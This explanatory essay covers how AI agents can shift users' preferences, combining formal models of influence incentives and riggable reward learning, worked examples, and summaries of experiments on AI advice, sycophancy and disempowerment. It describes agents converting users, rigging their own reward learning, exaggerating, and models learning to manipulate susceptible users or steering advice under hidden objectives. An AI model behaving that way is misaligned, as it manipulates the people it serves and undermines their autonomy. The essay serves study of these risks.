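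The assistant in that story has an influence incentive, which means that its objective rewards it for changing its principal's preferences. But an agent can also change someone's preferences without this incentive, because its choices form habits, narrow the options the person sees, and produce the data it later learns from.

### A model in which the person can change

Researchers usually model an agent's task as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues let the reward function change too, and call the result a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP):

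M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

S is the set of world states, such as which trips Maya has booked, and A is the set of actions open to the agent. Each θ in Θ is a state of the person, including her preferences, beliefs, mood and anything else that affects how she judges outcomes, and R_θ is her reward function in that state. T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a, taken in world state s with the person in state θ, leads to s′ and θ′. Because θ′ can depend on a, the agent's actions can change the reward function that scores them.

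Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP "normatively ambiguous" if no single policy (a rule for choosing actions) is best under every reward function the person could come to have. A designer then has to choose which of those reward functions count. That choice reduces the problem to an ordinary Markov decision process, but the model doesn't determine which choice is right.

Carroll and colleagues judge whether an agent has influenced someone by comparing how her reward function changes with how it would have changed if the agent had always done nothing. They say that an objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that scores best under it makes her reward function depart from this baseline. Their test also counts influence that is only a side effect.

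### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, an AI system decides at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. Bob scores the two actions as follows.

| | Show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | −100 | 10 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

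The example is normatively ambiguous because the best policy depends on which of his reward functions we use to judge it. The best policy is never to show him the theories under his natural reward function, even if he has come to believe them, but always to show them under the one he has as a conspiracy theorist.

Suppose the system maximizes real-time reward, which adds up the scores Bob gives at each step. The first act of influence lowers the total by 100 because natural Bob scores it, but each later act raises the total by 100 because the converted Bob is then doing the scoring.

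| Steps | Total if the system always does nothing | Total if it always influences him |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 12 | 120 | 1,000 |

Influencing Bob scores higher from the third step on. A defender of real-time reward could reply that the −100 is too small. If Bob dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, he should score the first step low enough to outweigh all the later gains. Carroll and colleagues answer that the converted Bob could then raise his own scores, and so on without end.

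Adding up the scores also assumes that a point from one Bob is worth the same as a point from the other. In another of their examples, a person gives the agent 5 for doing nothing and 0 for influencing her. Once influenced, she gives 25 for doing nothing and 20 for influencing her. Both versions of her want the agent to do nothing, but over two steps, doing nothing twice earns 10, while influencing her first and then doing nothing earns 25. An agent scored on Maya's satisfaction ratings could likewise raise its score by making her a more generous rater, without serving her any better.

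Some influence is welcome. Suppose Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She dislikes the nudge while she is tired, but once she has energy, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Carroll and colleagues give Diana the same numbers as Bob, so an objective that uses only those numbers has to treat the two alike, even though many people would approve of nudging Diana but object to converting Bob.

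### Whose scores count in training

The example of Derek, adapted from Parfit, poses a problem for different objectives. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, he hates it and scores each step −10.

Common training methods resemble four objectives, which differ in whose scores count and how far ahead the agent looks. The table shows the best policy under each when Bob starts in his natural state and the interaction lasts at least three steps.

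| Objective | Whose scores count | Similar training method | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | Recommender systems trained to maximize clicks over a long period | Convert him | Leave him alone |
| Final reward | The person's at the end, for every step | Asking raters to judge a finished answer | Convert him | Push him to write until the last step |
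| Initial reward | The person's at the start, for every step | Learning someone's preferences once, then training on them | Leave him alone | Push him to write |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | Recommender systems that choose only the next item | Leave him alone | Push him to write |

These matches are approximate, because real training mixes feedback from many people and rarely specifies which version of a person gave it. They also depend on what counts as a step. Training a chatbot on human ratings resembles final reward if each word fragment is a step, but myopic reward if each reply is a step.

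There is a good reason to use final reward, since people often judge things better in hindsight, but it ignores the preferences they held earlier. An agent maximizing it would convert Bob even in a single step, because the converted Bob would score that outcome at 100, compared with 10 for doing nothing. With Derek, the agent's best plan is to make him write for as long as possible and then stop, so that he is ambitious again when he looks back. If a company judged Maya's agent only by how pleased she was after five years, the agent could score higher by changing her in ways she would have rejected at every earlier point.

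Initial reward seems to avoid this problem, because the agent can't raise its score by changing the person's preferences. Its main fault is lock-in, or holding a person to preferences they would otherwise have left behind. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the highest-scoring policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories, and to convert him again if he drifts back to his natural state by chance. Carroll and colleagues also describe Charlie, whose therapy chatbot learns his preferences while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would then encourage those patterns, even if he would have come to question them without it.

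An agent can also lock in someone's preferences by keeping them from new experiences. In a cooking video game that Carroll and colleagues discuss, a player at first cares only about serving dishes, but comes to enjoy any task by doing it. A robot partner trained on the player's initial preferences has an incentive to stop the player from ever picking up an onion, even when an onion would be useful. Maya's agent would be doing the same if it never suggested a first train journey because she might like it.

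Relearning the preferences from time to time may not help. If the system asks the converted Bob what he wants, he will ask for more conspiracy theories. A review every five months gives Maya a chance to correct an outdated preference, but it is a weak safeguard if the agent has shaped her answer.

Optimizing initial reward can even push a person away from the preferences it serves. In the Derek example, ambitious Derek gives a high score to writing poetry, so the assistant pushes him into it. He then loses his ambition, becomes unhappy and wants to quit. The assistant keeps pushing because initial reward doesn't count his new scores, which Carroll and colleagues show can be arbitrarily low in examples like this one. Real-time reward does better here because it counts those scores.

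With myopic reward, an agent is rewarded only for its next step, so it gains nothing by changing what a person will want later, but that step can still change the person. The agent leaves Bob alone if he still has his natural preferences, but if he has already become a conspiracy theorist, it keeps him one because the next step then earns a reward of 100.

### Planning further ahead

A longer planning horizon makes influence more worthwhile, because the agent has more time to recover the cost. Carroll and colleagues prove a version of this for real-time reward, under the following conditions:

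- There are finitely many states and actions, and every action has a certain outcome.
- The person has only two possible reward functions, and starts with the first.
- The agent can bring about the second only by taking a particular influence action, which is within its reach.
- The person can never go back to the first.

Suppose that once the agent has influenced the person, some policy earns a higher average reward per step than any policy could without the influence, and the gap exceeds a fixed positive amount. By the theorem, every optimal policy will then influence the person if the horizon is long enough. This holds because any reward lost by influencing the person is lost once, while the gain recurs at every step afterward.

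For example, suppose making Maya love package tours would subtract 100 points of satisfaction at first and then add 2 points every month after that. An agent that planned one year ahead would lose 76 points by doing this, but one that planned five years ahead would gain 20.

The theorem's conditions are strict. They don't cover Bob, who returns to his natural state when the system stops, though the system still does better by influencing him. Few changes in Maya's tastes are strictly irreversible either. So the theorem is better evidence about the direction of the effect than about how long a horizon is too long.

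A short horizon can be worse, however, as with clickbait. A misleading headline earns a click now but makes the reader trust later recommendations less. Suppose an honest message from Maya's agent earns 5 points and an exaggerated one ("Only two seats left!") earns 8, but after one exaggeration each later message earns only 1. An agent that looks one message ahead will exaggerate, even though over 12 messages honesty earns 60 points and exaggerating from the start earns 19. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to reduce clickbait. But an agent scored over a fixed period would still gain by exaggerating in its last message, because the lost trust could no longer lower its score.

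With a longer horizon, an agent that works for years therefore uses fewer tricks that Maya would come to resent, but it gains an incentive to change her preferences in ways she would come to like. Her later complaints can expose the tricks, but she has no reason to complain about changes she likes.

An agent may also plan further ahead than it appears to. Carroll and colleagues consider a recommender that chooses one video at a time, picking whichever gives the highest predicted watch time for the whole session. Each round of retraining uses data from sessions run by the previous version, so the recommender's predictions come to include the effects of its own later choices. If the predictions are accurate enough, repeated retraining leads to the same policy as planning the whole session in advance. Similarly, an agent that picked each of Maya's bookings by the predicted chance that she would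 still subscribe in a year could end up planning a year ahead.

### Steering what the agent learns

So far, the agent has known every reward function in advance. Maya's agent has to learn her reward function while acting on it, so it may be able to choose what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) explains when this can happen, using the example of a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. The answer from the first parent the child asks settles the child's reward function. A future banker will then earn a reward of 10, but a future doctor only 1.

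| What the child knows | Effect of choosing which parent to ask | Type of learning |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, but not what they will say | None, since either parent reveals the same fact | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently | It may change the answer, but not the odds | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father will say doctor | It decides the career | Riggable |

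Learning is "unriggable" if the average of the reward functions the agent might learn, weighted by their probability, is the same whatever policy it follows. It is "uninfluenceable" if what the agent learns depends only on facts it can discover but not alter. Uninfluenceable learning is always unriggable, but unriggable learning can still go wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. Both reward functions remain equally likely, but the agent will reverse the rule because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

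When learning is riggable, an agent may ask pointless questions or avoid useful ones. Armstrong and colleagues trained simple agents on a small grid with the two parents, money for a banker and a stethoscope for a doctor. When both parents were certain to say "doctor," the agent asked neither. Without an answer, it gave each career's reward function half weight, so it went for the money and scored 4.9 by that weighting. Under the reward function both parents would have given it, it scored −0.1, when it could have scored 0.9.

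Maya's agent might avoid a review for the same reason. Suppose it suspects that she has turned against flying, and that train holidays are harder to arrange to her satisfaction. Asking her would replace an easily satisfied reward function with a harder one. In the earlier value-of-information calculations, an answer could never have negative value, because Maya's true preference was fixed and the answer only helped the agent serve it. If the answer also changes what counts as success, the agent can score higher by not asking. It could also ask when she is likely to favour flying, such as the day after a train had left her stranded for five hours.

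Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it runs. An agent told to follow the reward function that someone put in an envelope an hour ago can't change that function, but an agent told to follow whatever the envelope will contain in an hour can write the contents itself. Long delegation poses a dilemma because treating Maya's answers from the first afternoon as final prevents the agent from steering them but locks her in, while accepting new answers for five years lets the agent influence them.

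### Maya's holidays

The theorems and examples so far describe which policies score best, but a real agent may never find those policies. It can still narrow Maya's tastes without planning to.

Suppose Maya takes four short breaks a year and likes the beach and the mountains equally. Her agent happens to find a cheap beach break first, and she accepts it. The agent estimates the chance that she will accept each kind of break with the formula TEPA uses for memory entries, counting each acceptance as support and each refusal as conflict. It always proposes the kind with the higher estimate. After the first break, its estimate is 67% for the beach and 50% for the mountains, so it proposes the beach again. After 20 proposals, 18 of which she accepted, the estimate is 86% for the beach and still 50% for the mountains. The agent won't propose the mountains until she has turned down more beach breaks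 than she has accepted.

The agent's estimate of how much she likes the beach is about right, since she accepts nine in ten of the beach trips it suggests. But it never suggests the mountains, just as it never shows her a direct flight, so her replies can't correct its estimate of how much she likes them.

Maya's own preferences haven't changed in this example, but they probably would. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people often come to value an option more after choosing it and value the rejected one less. This happens most often when their initial preferences are weak or uncertain. Past investment also makes people persist with a course of action, even when stopping would be better. Maya's taste in holidays is likely to change because she had no strong view to begin with and has since bought the snorkels.

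Agarwal and Brown (2024), in *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences*, model this kind of feedback. A recommender shows a person a menu, and the person chooses item i from it with probability

fᵢ(v) / (sum of fⱼ(v) over every item j on the menu)

Here v records how often the person has chosen each item, with recent choices counting more, and each f converts that record into a score. Every menu therefore affects the next choice and, through v, later ones.

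Suppose Maya scores each kind of break at 0.2 plus 0.8 times its share of the breaks she remembers, and that in that share each break counts 0.8 times as much as the one after it. She starts with equal memories of both kinds. The agent books only beach breaks for a while and then offers her both.

| Beach breaks in a row | Chance that she picks the beach when offered both |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 4 | 70% |
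| 8 | 78% |
| 20 | 83% |

After five years, Maya really does prefer the beach. She will say so if the agent asks, and she will usually choose it if offered both kinds of break. But the agent can't tell from either test whether it discovered this preference or produced it. To tell, it would need a baseline of what Maya would have chosen if she had been offered both from the start. In this model, she would have picked the beach about half the time on average.

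The effect also takes a long time to fade. If the agent offers both kinds of break from then on, her chance of picking the beach falls to about 67% after ten more breaks, or two and a half years. These numbers are assumptions, which nobody has measured for holidays.

An agent that did have an influence incentive could use the same feedback. Agarwal and Brown studied how a recommender can do well for itself when its menus shape what people like. They assumed that familiarity makes people like things more and that recent choices count most. They proved that, under some further conditions, a recommender that controls only the menus can over time do nearly as well as if it could dictate almost any fixed mix of choices.

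Ordinary testing can miss the loop. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) notes that simulated feedback may not match how real users behave, especially when recommendations influence their later preferences. A simulated Maya with fixed tastes would still like the mountains after 20 beach breaks. The paper also describes agents that store preferences in records users can inspect and correct. This would help Maya if the agent had misjudged her, but after five years "prefers the beach" would match her taste, so she would see nothing to correct.

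An agent can also slow a change that is already under way. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a person whose values V adapt to changing conditions E, while an assistant's record M follows the person and pulls them back toward it:

change in V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

change in M = λ(V − M)

E is the values that would best suit current conditions, α is how strongly the assistant pulls on the person, w is how fast the person adapts, and λ is how fast the assistant updates its record. If conditions change at a steady speed, the person ends up (α + λ)/(λw) steps behind them, and the assistant ends up 1/λ steps behind the person.

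| Pull (α) | Assistant's updating (λ) | Steps the person is behind, with w = 0.05 | Further steps the assistant is behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 120 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 24 | 2 |

If each step is a week, a moderate pull would leave Maya 40 weeks behind her own circumstances instead of 20. The gap between her and the agent doesn't depend on the pull, so the agent would seem to understand her equally well however much it held her back. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap," because in their model people decide how much to use the assistant by how closely it matches them. In one simulation where conditions changed suddenly and the assistants had a strong pull, people stayed badly adapted but kept using their assistants heavily.

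The model assumes a pull toward the past, so these results don't show that real assistants have one. It is also doubtful that any one set of values best suits a person's circumstances. In the model, faster updating removes most of the extra delay (last row of the table). But an agent that updated its record of Maya that quickly would also follow her passing moods.

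## How far have AI systems been shown to change what people want?

The theory of influence incentives assumes that an AI system can convert Bob, but it takes experiments to show how easily assistants change real people. The evidence is strong for choices made with an AI present, thinner for attitudes reported later, and almost nonexistent for lasting preferences. Suppose Maya's agent has been proposing beach breaks for years. She may accept the next one because it's on offer. She may also tell a researcher some weeks later that she likes beaches more than she used to. But the agent has given her a lasting preference only if she still picks the beach long afterward, when the agent is no longer involved.

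Before 2025, the evidence came mostly from single sessions, social media feeds and simulations. Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, had 1,506 people write about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that favored one side, and both their texts and their answers to a survey afterward leaned that way. The effects of recommender systems were harder to establish. Guess and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, gave some Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 US election. The users saw different posts, but their political attitudes didn't change significantly. Williams and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained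 language models to win approval from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate the susceptible users, even when these made up only 2% of the total, and behaved normally with the rest. Since 2025, researchers have randomly assigned thousands of real people to weeks of AI use and searched more than a million real conversations for signs of harm.

### An hour with an agent that takes sides

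*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a randomized trial from the Anthropic Fellows Program. Fifty practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to separate causes from coincidences, used Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code to analyze data from a fictional farming cooperative. They recommended whether the cooperative should extend an advisory program to all its farms or end it.

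Before reaching a final recommendation, participants in *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) had to make four judgment calls on which experts could reasonably differ: whether to measure crop yield per hectare or relative to operating costs, which statistical comparison to use, which farms to cover, and whether to weight farms by their production. A coin flip secretly determined which option the agent would favor for each call and for the final recommendation. The agent had to argue honestly for that option and give way if the data clearly contradicted it.

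On the four judgment calls, participants sided with the agent 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. On average, they were therefore 72 percentage points more likely to pick an option when the agent favored it than when it favored the alternative (86% versus 14%). Participants who had already taken a side were 53 points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed. The agent's position on the final recommendation had a smaller effect of 17 points, which was not statistically significant. But in an exploratory analysis, the coin flips on the four earlier calls predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The agent could therefore steer the conclusion through choices that looked purely technical.

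The analysts had some reason to defer to the agent. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. An analyst who has seen the agent get the hard parts right may sensibly accept its view on a close call. That reasoning wouldn't apply to Maya's tastes, because an agent can be good at finding fares without knowing how much she values an hour of her time.

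### Agreement as evidence

More than half of the participants rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent, even though participants recalled most of their decisions accurately.

This is a serious problem for re-elicitation. Suppose Maya's agent has spent a year telling her, every time it books a connection, that it was good value. At the next review, she says she prefers cheap flights because they are good value, and she believes this reason is her own. The agent then records her answer as a preference she stated herself, which makes it look more reliable than a guess from her behavior.

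A simple model shows how little Maya's agreement might prove. Suppose people adopt the agent's choice 72% of the time regardless of their own view, and otherwise follow their own view, which matches the agent's half the time. They then agree with the agent in 0.72 + 0.28/2 = 86% of cases, as in the trial. If Maya is equally likely to want cheap or direct flights, and is as easily led as the analysts, her agreement that cheap is best raises the probability that she wants cheap flights only from 50% to 58%. Her disagreement would be almost conclusive evidence that she wants direct flights. Maya probably has firmer views about her own time than an analyst has about weighting farms, so the real figure should be higher than 58%. Still, if an agent argues for an option before asking about it, agreement is much weaker evidence of what the person wants than disagreement is.

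However, the trial doesn't show that the agent changed what anyone wanted. Participants chose methods for an invented client in one session of about an hour, and the trial didn't test which methods they would choose on their own a month later. The agent may have persuaded some of them, while others may have just gone along with it. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) also notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, though that is unlikely to explain a difference of 72 points.

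Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in the journal PNAS that comes closer to Maya's decisions. Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues had 233 people rate their options in everyday situations, such as buying a fitness tracker or handling a fight with a friend, before and after consulting an AI adviser. Some advisers had a hidden objective to promote an inferior option, and they multiplied the odds that people would prefer it by roughly five to eight, a shift of up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones. In the financial decisions, 87% of participants called one version of the hidden-objective adviser helpful and 79% called the other helpful, compared with 98% for the neutral adviser. A company that relied on satisfaction ratings could easily miss the difference.

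People seem harder to persuade when they are giving away money. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much to donate to charity. They gave £25.80 on average after advice from an AI, £28.30 after advice from a person and £30.40 after no advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant. But this is weak evidence that AI advice had no effect, since the data favored that conclusion by only about 2.4 to 1. An average would also hide any influence that raised some donations and lowered others.

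### Models with preferences of their own

In the Fellows trial, a coin flip decided which side the agent took, but models can also favor an option without being told to. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), published by the UK AI Security Institute in August 2026, tested five leading models. The researchers first confirmed, using two methods, that each model's preferences were consistent, then had the models advise simulated users whose priorities sometimes matched those preferences and sometimes clashed with them. All five models gave donation advice that matched their own preferences, without any instruction to act on them. The models also refused requests more often when the requests involved entities they liked less.

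The models' preferences had little effect on how well they worked. On a question-answering test, two models were slightly more accurate for entities they preferred, by less than one percentage point. One model showed the opposite pattern, and two showed neither. On complex agentic tasks, Slama and colleagues found no evidence that preferences affected performance. However, *Value Leakage* (2026) found that models' persistence with a task varied with who would receive the resulting donation. It is therefore unclear whether Maya's agent would work less hard on a train booking if it favored planes, but there is better evidence that this preference could slant its advice.

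Slama and colleagues simulated the users, so their study shows that models give slanted advice but not that people take it. In the Fellows trial, people did take slanted advice, but the researchers supplied the slant. An experiment that tested both whether a model slants its advice and whether people then take it would be especially relevant to long delegation. This is because a model's own preference could push Maya the same way on all 60 trips, whereas a slant chosen by coin flip would vary from trip to trip.

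### Weeks of repeated use

Three large randomized trials followed people who talked to an AI regularly for three or four weeks. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson et al., 2025) adjusted a model's internal activity to make it more or less "relationship-seeking," meaning warm, personal and inclined to befriend the user. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner et al., 2026) compared an AI that affirmed users' views with a neutral one, a challenging one and no AI. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang et al., 2026), a collaboration with OpenAI, varied whether people talked to ChatGPT about personal matters, other matters or anything they liked.

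| Trial | Participants and length | What changed | What showed no significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 UK adults, four weeks | Relationship-seeking models raised the wish for future AI companionship by 5.8 points out of 100 | Emotional health, social health |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 US adults, three weeks | Compared with neutral AI, affirming AI narrowed people's preference for advice from friends and family over AI by 0.37 points out of 7 (d = 0.19) and lowered satisfaction with their social interactions by 0.19 points (d = 0.20) | Time spent with others, intellectual humility, feeling understood by other people |
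| Shi and colleagues | 981 people, four weeks | After personal conversations, people became more willing to discuss personal issues with an AI and less willing to do so with a human | No such shift when conversations stayed off personal subjects |

The statistic d is the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. At d = 0.20, the average person who used the affirming AI was about as satisfied with their social interactions as someone at the 42nd percentile of the neutral group. This effect is small for one person but could matter across millions of users.

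Kirk and colleagues found that about 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but by the twentieth session the advantage had shrunk to 4 points. People also grew sadder about ending their conversations, and their sadness rose faster with the relationship-seeking models. If Maya were like that 23%, an agent that treated her daily use as proof that she valued it would misread her.

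Repetition seems to matter, because in a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one conversation, the relationship-seeking models had no significant effect on the wish for companionship a month later. Letting the model remember earlier conversations mostly made little difference. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalized chatbots, similarly found that users felt closer to the chatbot over successive sessions in every condition. These results are mildly reassuring about agents with long memories, but remembering a chat is very different from managing someone's calendar.

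In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, the shift in whom people wanted advice from appeared early and persisted, so multiplying the three-week effect up to five years would be wrong. The main comparison was with a neutral AI, which isolates the effect of affirmation but doesn't show how using AI affects people who would otherwise have gone without it. The researchers also chose topics where affirmation could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship.

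Shi and colleagues also ran two experiments with much shorter exposure. Participants first said whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Afterward, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The effect held even among people who had wanted the other partner, so whoever assigns someone's first experience also influences their next choice, as Maya's first beach break influenced hers.

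But some of this change is learning, because people who talked to the AI found it far more supportive than they had expected. Someone who tries a mountain holiday for the first time and enjoys it has learned something about mountain holidays, and few would say that the travel agent had manipulated their preferences. To distinguish learning from manipulation, researchers would need to know whether people still held the new preference after they had tried both options properly.

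Fang and colleagues published the rest of the findings from the four-week trial with OpenAI. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) reports that they also found no significant effects of the assigned conditions on other outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more did have worse outcomes, but the trial did not randomize the amount of use, so heavy use could just as easily result from loneliness as cause it.

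Most of these outcomes are about whether people want more AI and whether they would rather confide in it than in a friend. Maya's agent could influence her holidays, her spending and her views on flying, but the month-long trials did not test effects like these. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) looks beyond attitudes to AI and reports that people's moral judgments were still different 14 to 16 days later. But only 47 people, with an average age of 23, completed the follow-up, and two weeks is a short time for a change to be called lasting.

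Another way to test which effects last is to take AI away. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) randomly assigned some people to stop using AI for two weeks. In a survey of 442 participants two weeks after they were free to resume, those who had been assigned to stop were still less lonely than the control group. They also used AI somewhat less than before, but the drop was not statistically significant.

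Longer studies have no comparison group. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed 114 people for more than a year. Their self-rated dependence on AI rose, while their positive attitudes toward it weakened by 0.20 points on a five-point scale and their negative attitudes by 0.28. This resembles the gap between wanting and liking, but AI also spread through many workplaces in that time, and people can come to depend on a tool because their job requires it. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) used diaries and interviews to study how such changes feel to 16 young adults who had AI partners. Participants said the relationship had made them less interested in dating people, but also that it had raised their standards and given them the confidence to wait for someone who would treat them well. Some of them might therefore consider the change an improvement.

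### Signs of influence in real conversations

Trials cover only the uses that researchers assign. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) instead analyzed 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Claude during one week in December 2025. Other Claude models rated each conversation for "disempowerment potential," which could arise from confirming a user's delusions, making moral judgments for them, or taking over decisions that should express their values, among other behaviors. Severe cases of each type occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with under 1% of those on software.

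The researchers also looked for signs that the potential had become real. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief. In 0.018%, they appeared to have acted against their own values, for example by sending a message the AI had written and then regretting it because it didn't sound like them. Someone who talks to an assistant once a day has about 1,800 conversations in five years. At the average rate, there would be one conversation of the second kind for every three such users, though the real cases are probably concentrated among fewer people.

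Sharma and colleagues detected no cases in which a user's value judgments had actually become distorted. This is weak reassurance, because their method relied on signs such as regret or resentment within a single conversation. Someone whose values an assistant had changed might feel grateful rather than regretful. Separate conversations also can't show slow change over years. The ratings are approximate too, because although more than 95% fell within one level of a human's rating, the scale had only four levels.

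Users were more likely than usual to give a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. Training on such ratings could therefore reward the same behavior in real life that Williams and colleagues saw in simulation. A thumbs-up might also mean that the user was glad to have someone else decide, which is a large part of why people delegate. Among conversations with user feedback, the share with moderate or severe potential appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers couldn't establish why, but one possibility is that the mix of people leaving feedback changed.

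### A trial that could detect lasting change

None of these studies measured people's preferences over years of delegation and compared them with those of similar people who didn't delegate. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) has the nearest design. It randomly gave 400 social scientists access to Claude Code and surveyed them and a control group over six months. The scientists with access started 14% more empirical projects but didn't submit or post more papers. Anthropic set up the trial to study productivity, but a similar trial could track what people want.

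The experiment would recruit people who were about to hire an agent for their travel and randomly divide them into three groups. The first would get an agent that proposes and books trips. The second would get software that books whatever they pick from a full list. Comparing these two groups would separate the effect of delegating the choice from the effect of easier booking. The third would carry on as before. In the first group, a coin flip would decide whether each person's agent favored the beach or the mountains when both suited that person equally well. Participants would consent beforehand to using an agent that might have a hidden bias about something harmless.

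Twice a year, everyone would choose between real holiday vouchers on a neutral page, without the agent's help. The researchers would repeat some of the choices within days to measure noise. At the end, the agent group would go without the agent for six months and then choose again. If people who had the beach agent still picked the beach more often than people who had the mountain agent, the agent would have produced a lasting preference.

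Suppose 60% of one group and 50% of the other would pick the beach. The researchers would need about 390 people with each version of the agent at the final measurement to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. For a five-point difference, they would need about 1,560. They would have to start with many more people to allow for dropout. Ibrahim and colleagues lost 16% of their AI users in three weeks. If a fifth of the remaining participants left each year, only a third would remain after five years, so the trial would have to start with about 1,200 or 4,800 people per version. A two-year trial would need about half as many.

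The groups without an agent would be the baseline. Some people in them would have children, fall ill or change jobs during the trial, and random assignment would spread such events roughly evenly across all the groups. The researchers couldn't detect a change like Maya's turn against flying from vouchers, so they would also have to ask everyone an open question about their values once a year.

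## Can an agent's influence be limited without blocking wanted change?

After she recovers from her illness, Maya asks her agent to help her learn to enjoy exercise. If it succeeds, she will want things she wouldn't have wanted without it, so by the usual test the agent will have influenced her. A ban on influence would forbid the help she asked for, along with most tutoring and therapy. Carroll and colleagues point out that beneficial influence may be the main reason to build some systems, such as educational assistants and therapy chatbots.

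### Changing how the agent is scored

Carroll and colleagues compare several repairs to the objectives that reward an agent for converting Bob. One is natural-shifts reward, which scores the agent by the preferences the person would have had at each moment if the agent had done nothing:

maximize the expected value of Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | no agent) × R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

This protects Bob, who would have kept scoring every conspiracy theory at −100 without the system's influence. It also reduces lock-in, because if Charlie would have come to question his unhealthy patterns of thought, his therapy chatbot earns no reward for encouraging them after that point. But it fails Derek, who would have stayed ambitious and gone on dreaming of poetry without the assistant. His ambitious preferences are therefore used to score every step, and the assistant pushes him into a life he hates.

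Constrained real-time reward uses the scores the person gives at each step, but allows only policies that let their preferences develop as they would have anyway. Derek is safe under this rule, because making him a poet would end his ambition. But the rule also forbids the trainer from nudging Diana off her couch, because that would energize her and change what she wants. In most of the paper's examples, the rule permits only doing nothing.

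With privileged reward, designers choose one of the person's reward functions and score everything by it. Choosing natural Bob's reward function protects him, and choosing energized Diana's gets her exercising. Designers can't base that choice on the numbers alone, because Bob's and Diana's are identical.

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, starts from "unambiguous desirability." A policy π qualifies only if

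EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing), for every reward function θ the person could reach

where EU_θ is the expected total score under θ. Among the policies that qualify, the agent picks one that no other qualifying policy improves on for one self without making another worse off. In their example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and an AI system could talk Taylor into either. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which is better, but both of them, and the Taylor who is stuck now, think that staying stuck is worst. The system may therefore encourage either career. The rule also never compares one self's scores with another's, so it wouldn't matter whether the earlier Maya cared twice as much about flights as she does now.

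But a single objection can block an action. Tired Diana scores a nudge at −100, so the trainer can't nudge her. The reachable selves also include any that manipulation could produce. If some campaign could make Maya hate exercise, that version of Maya could veto the running plan even if the campaign never happened.

| Rule | Bob | Derek | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural-shifts reward | Leave him alone | Push him to write | Leave her on the couch |
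| Constrained real-time reward | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Leave her on the couch |
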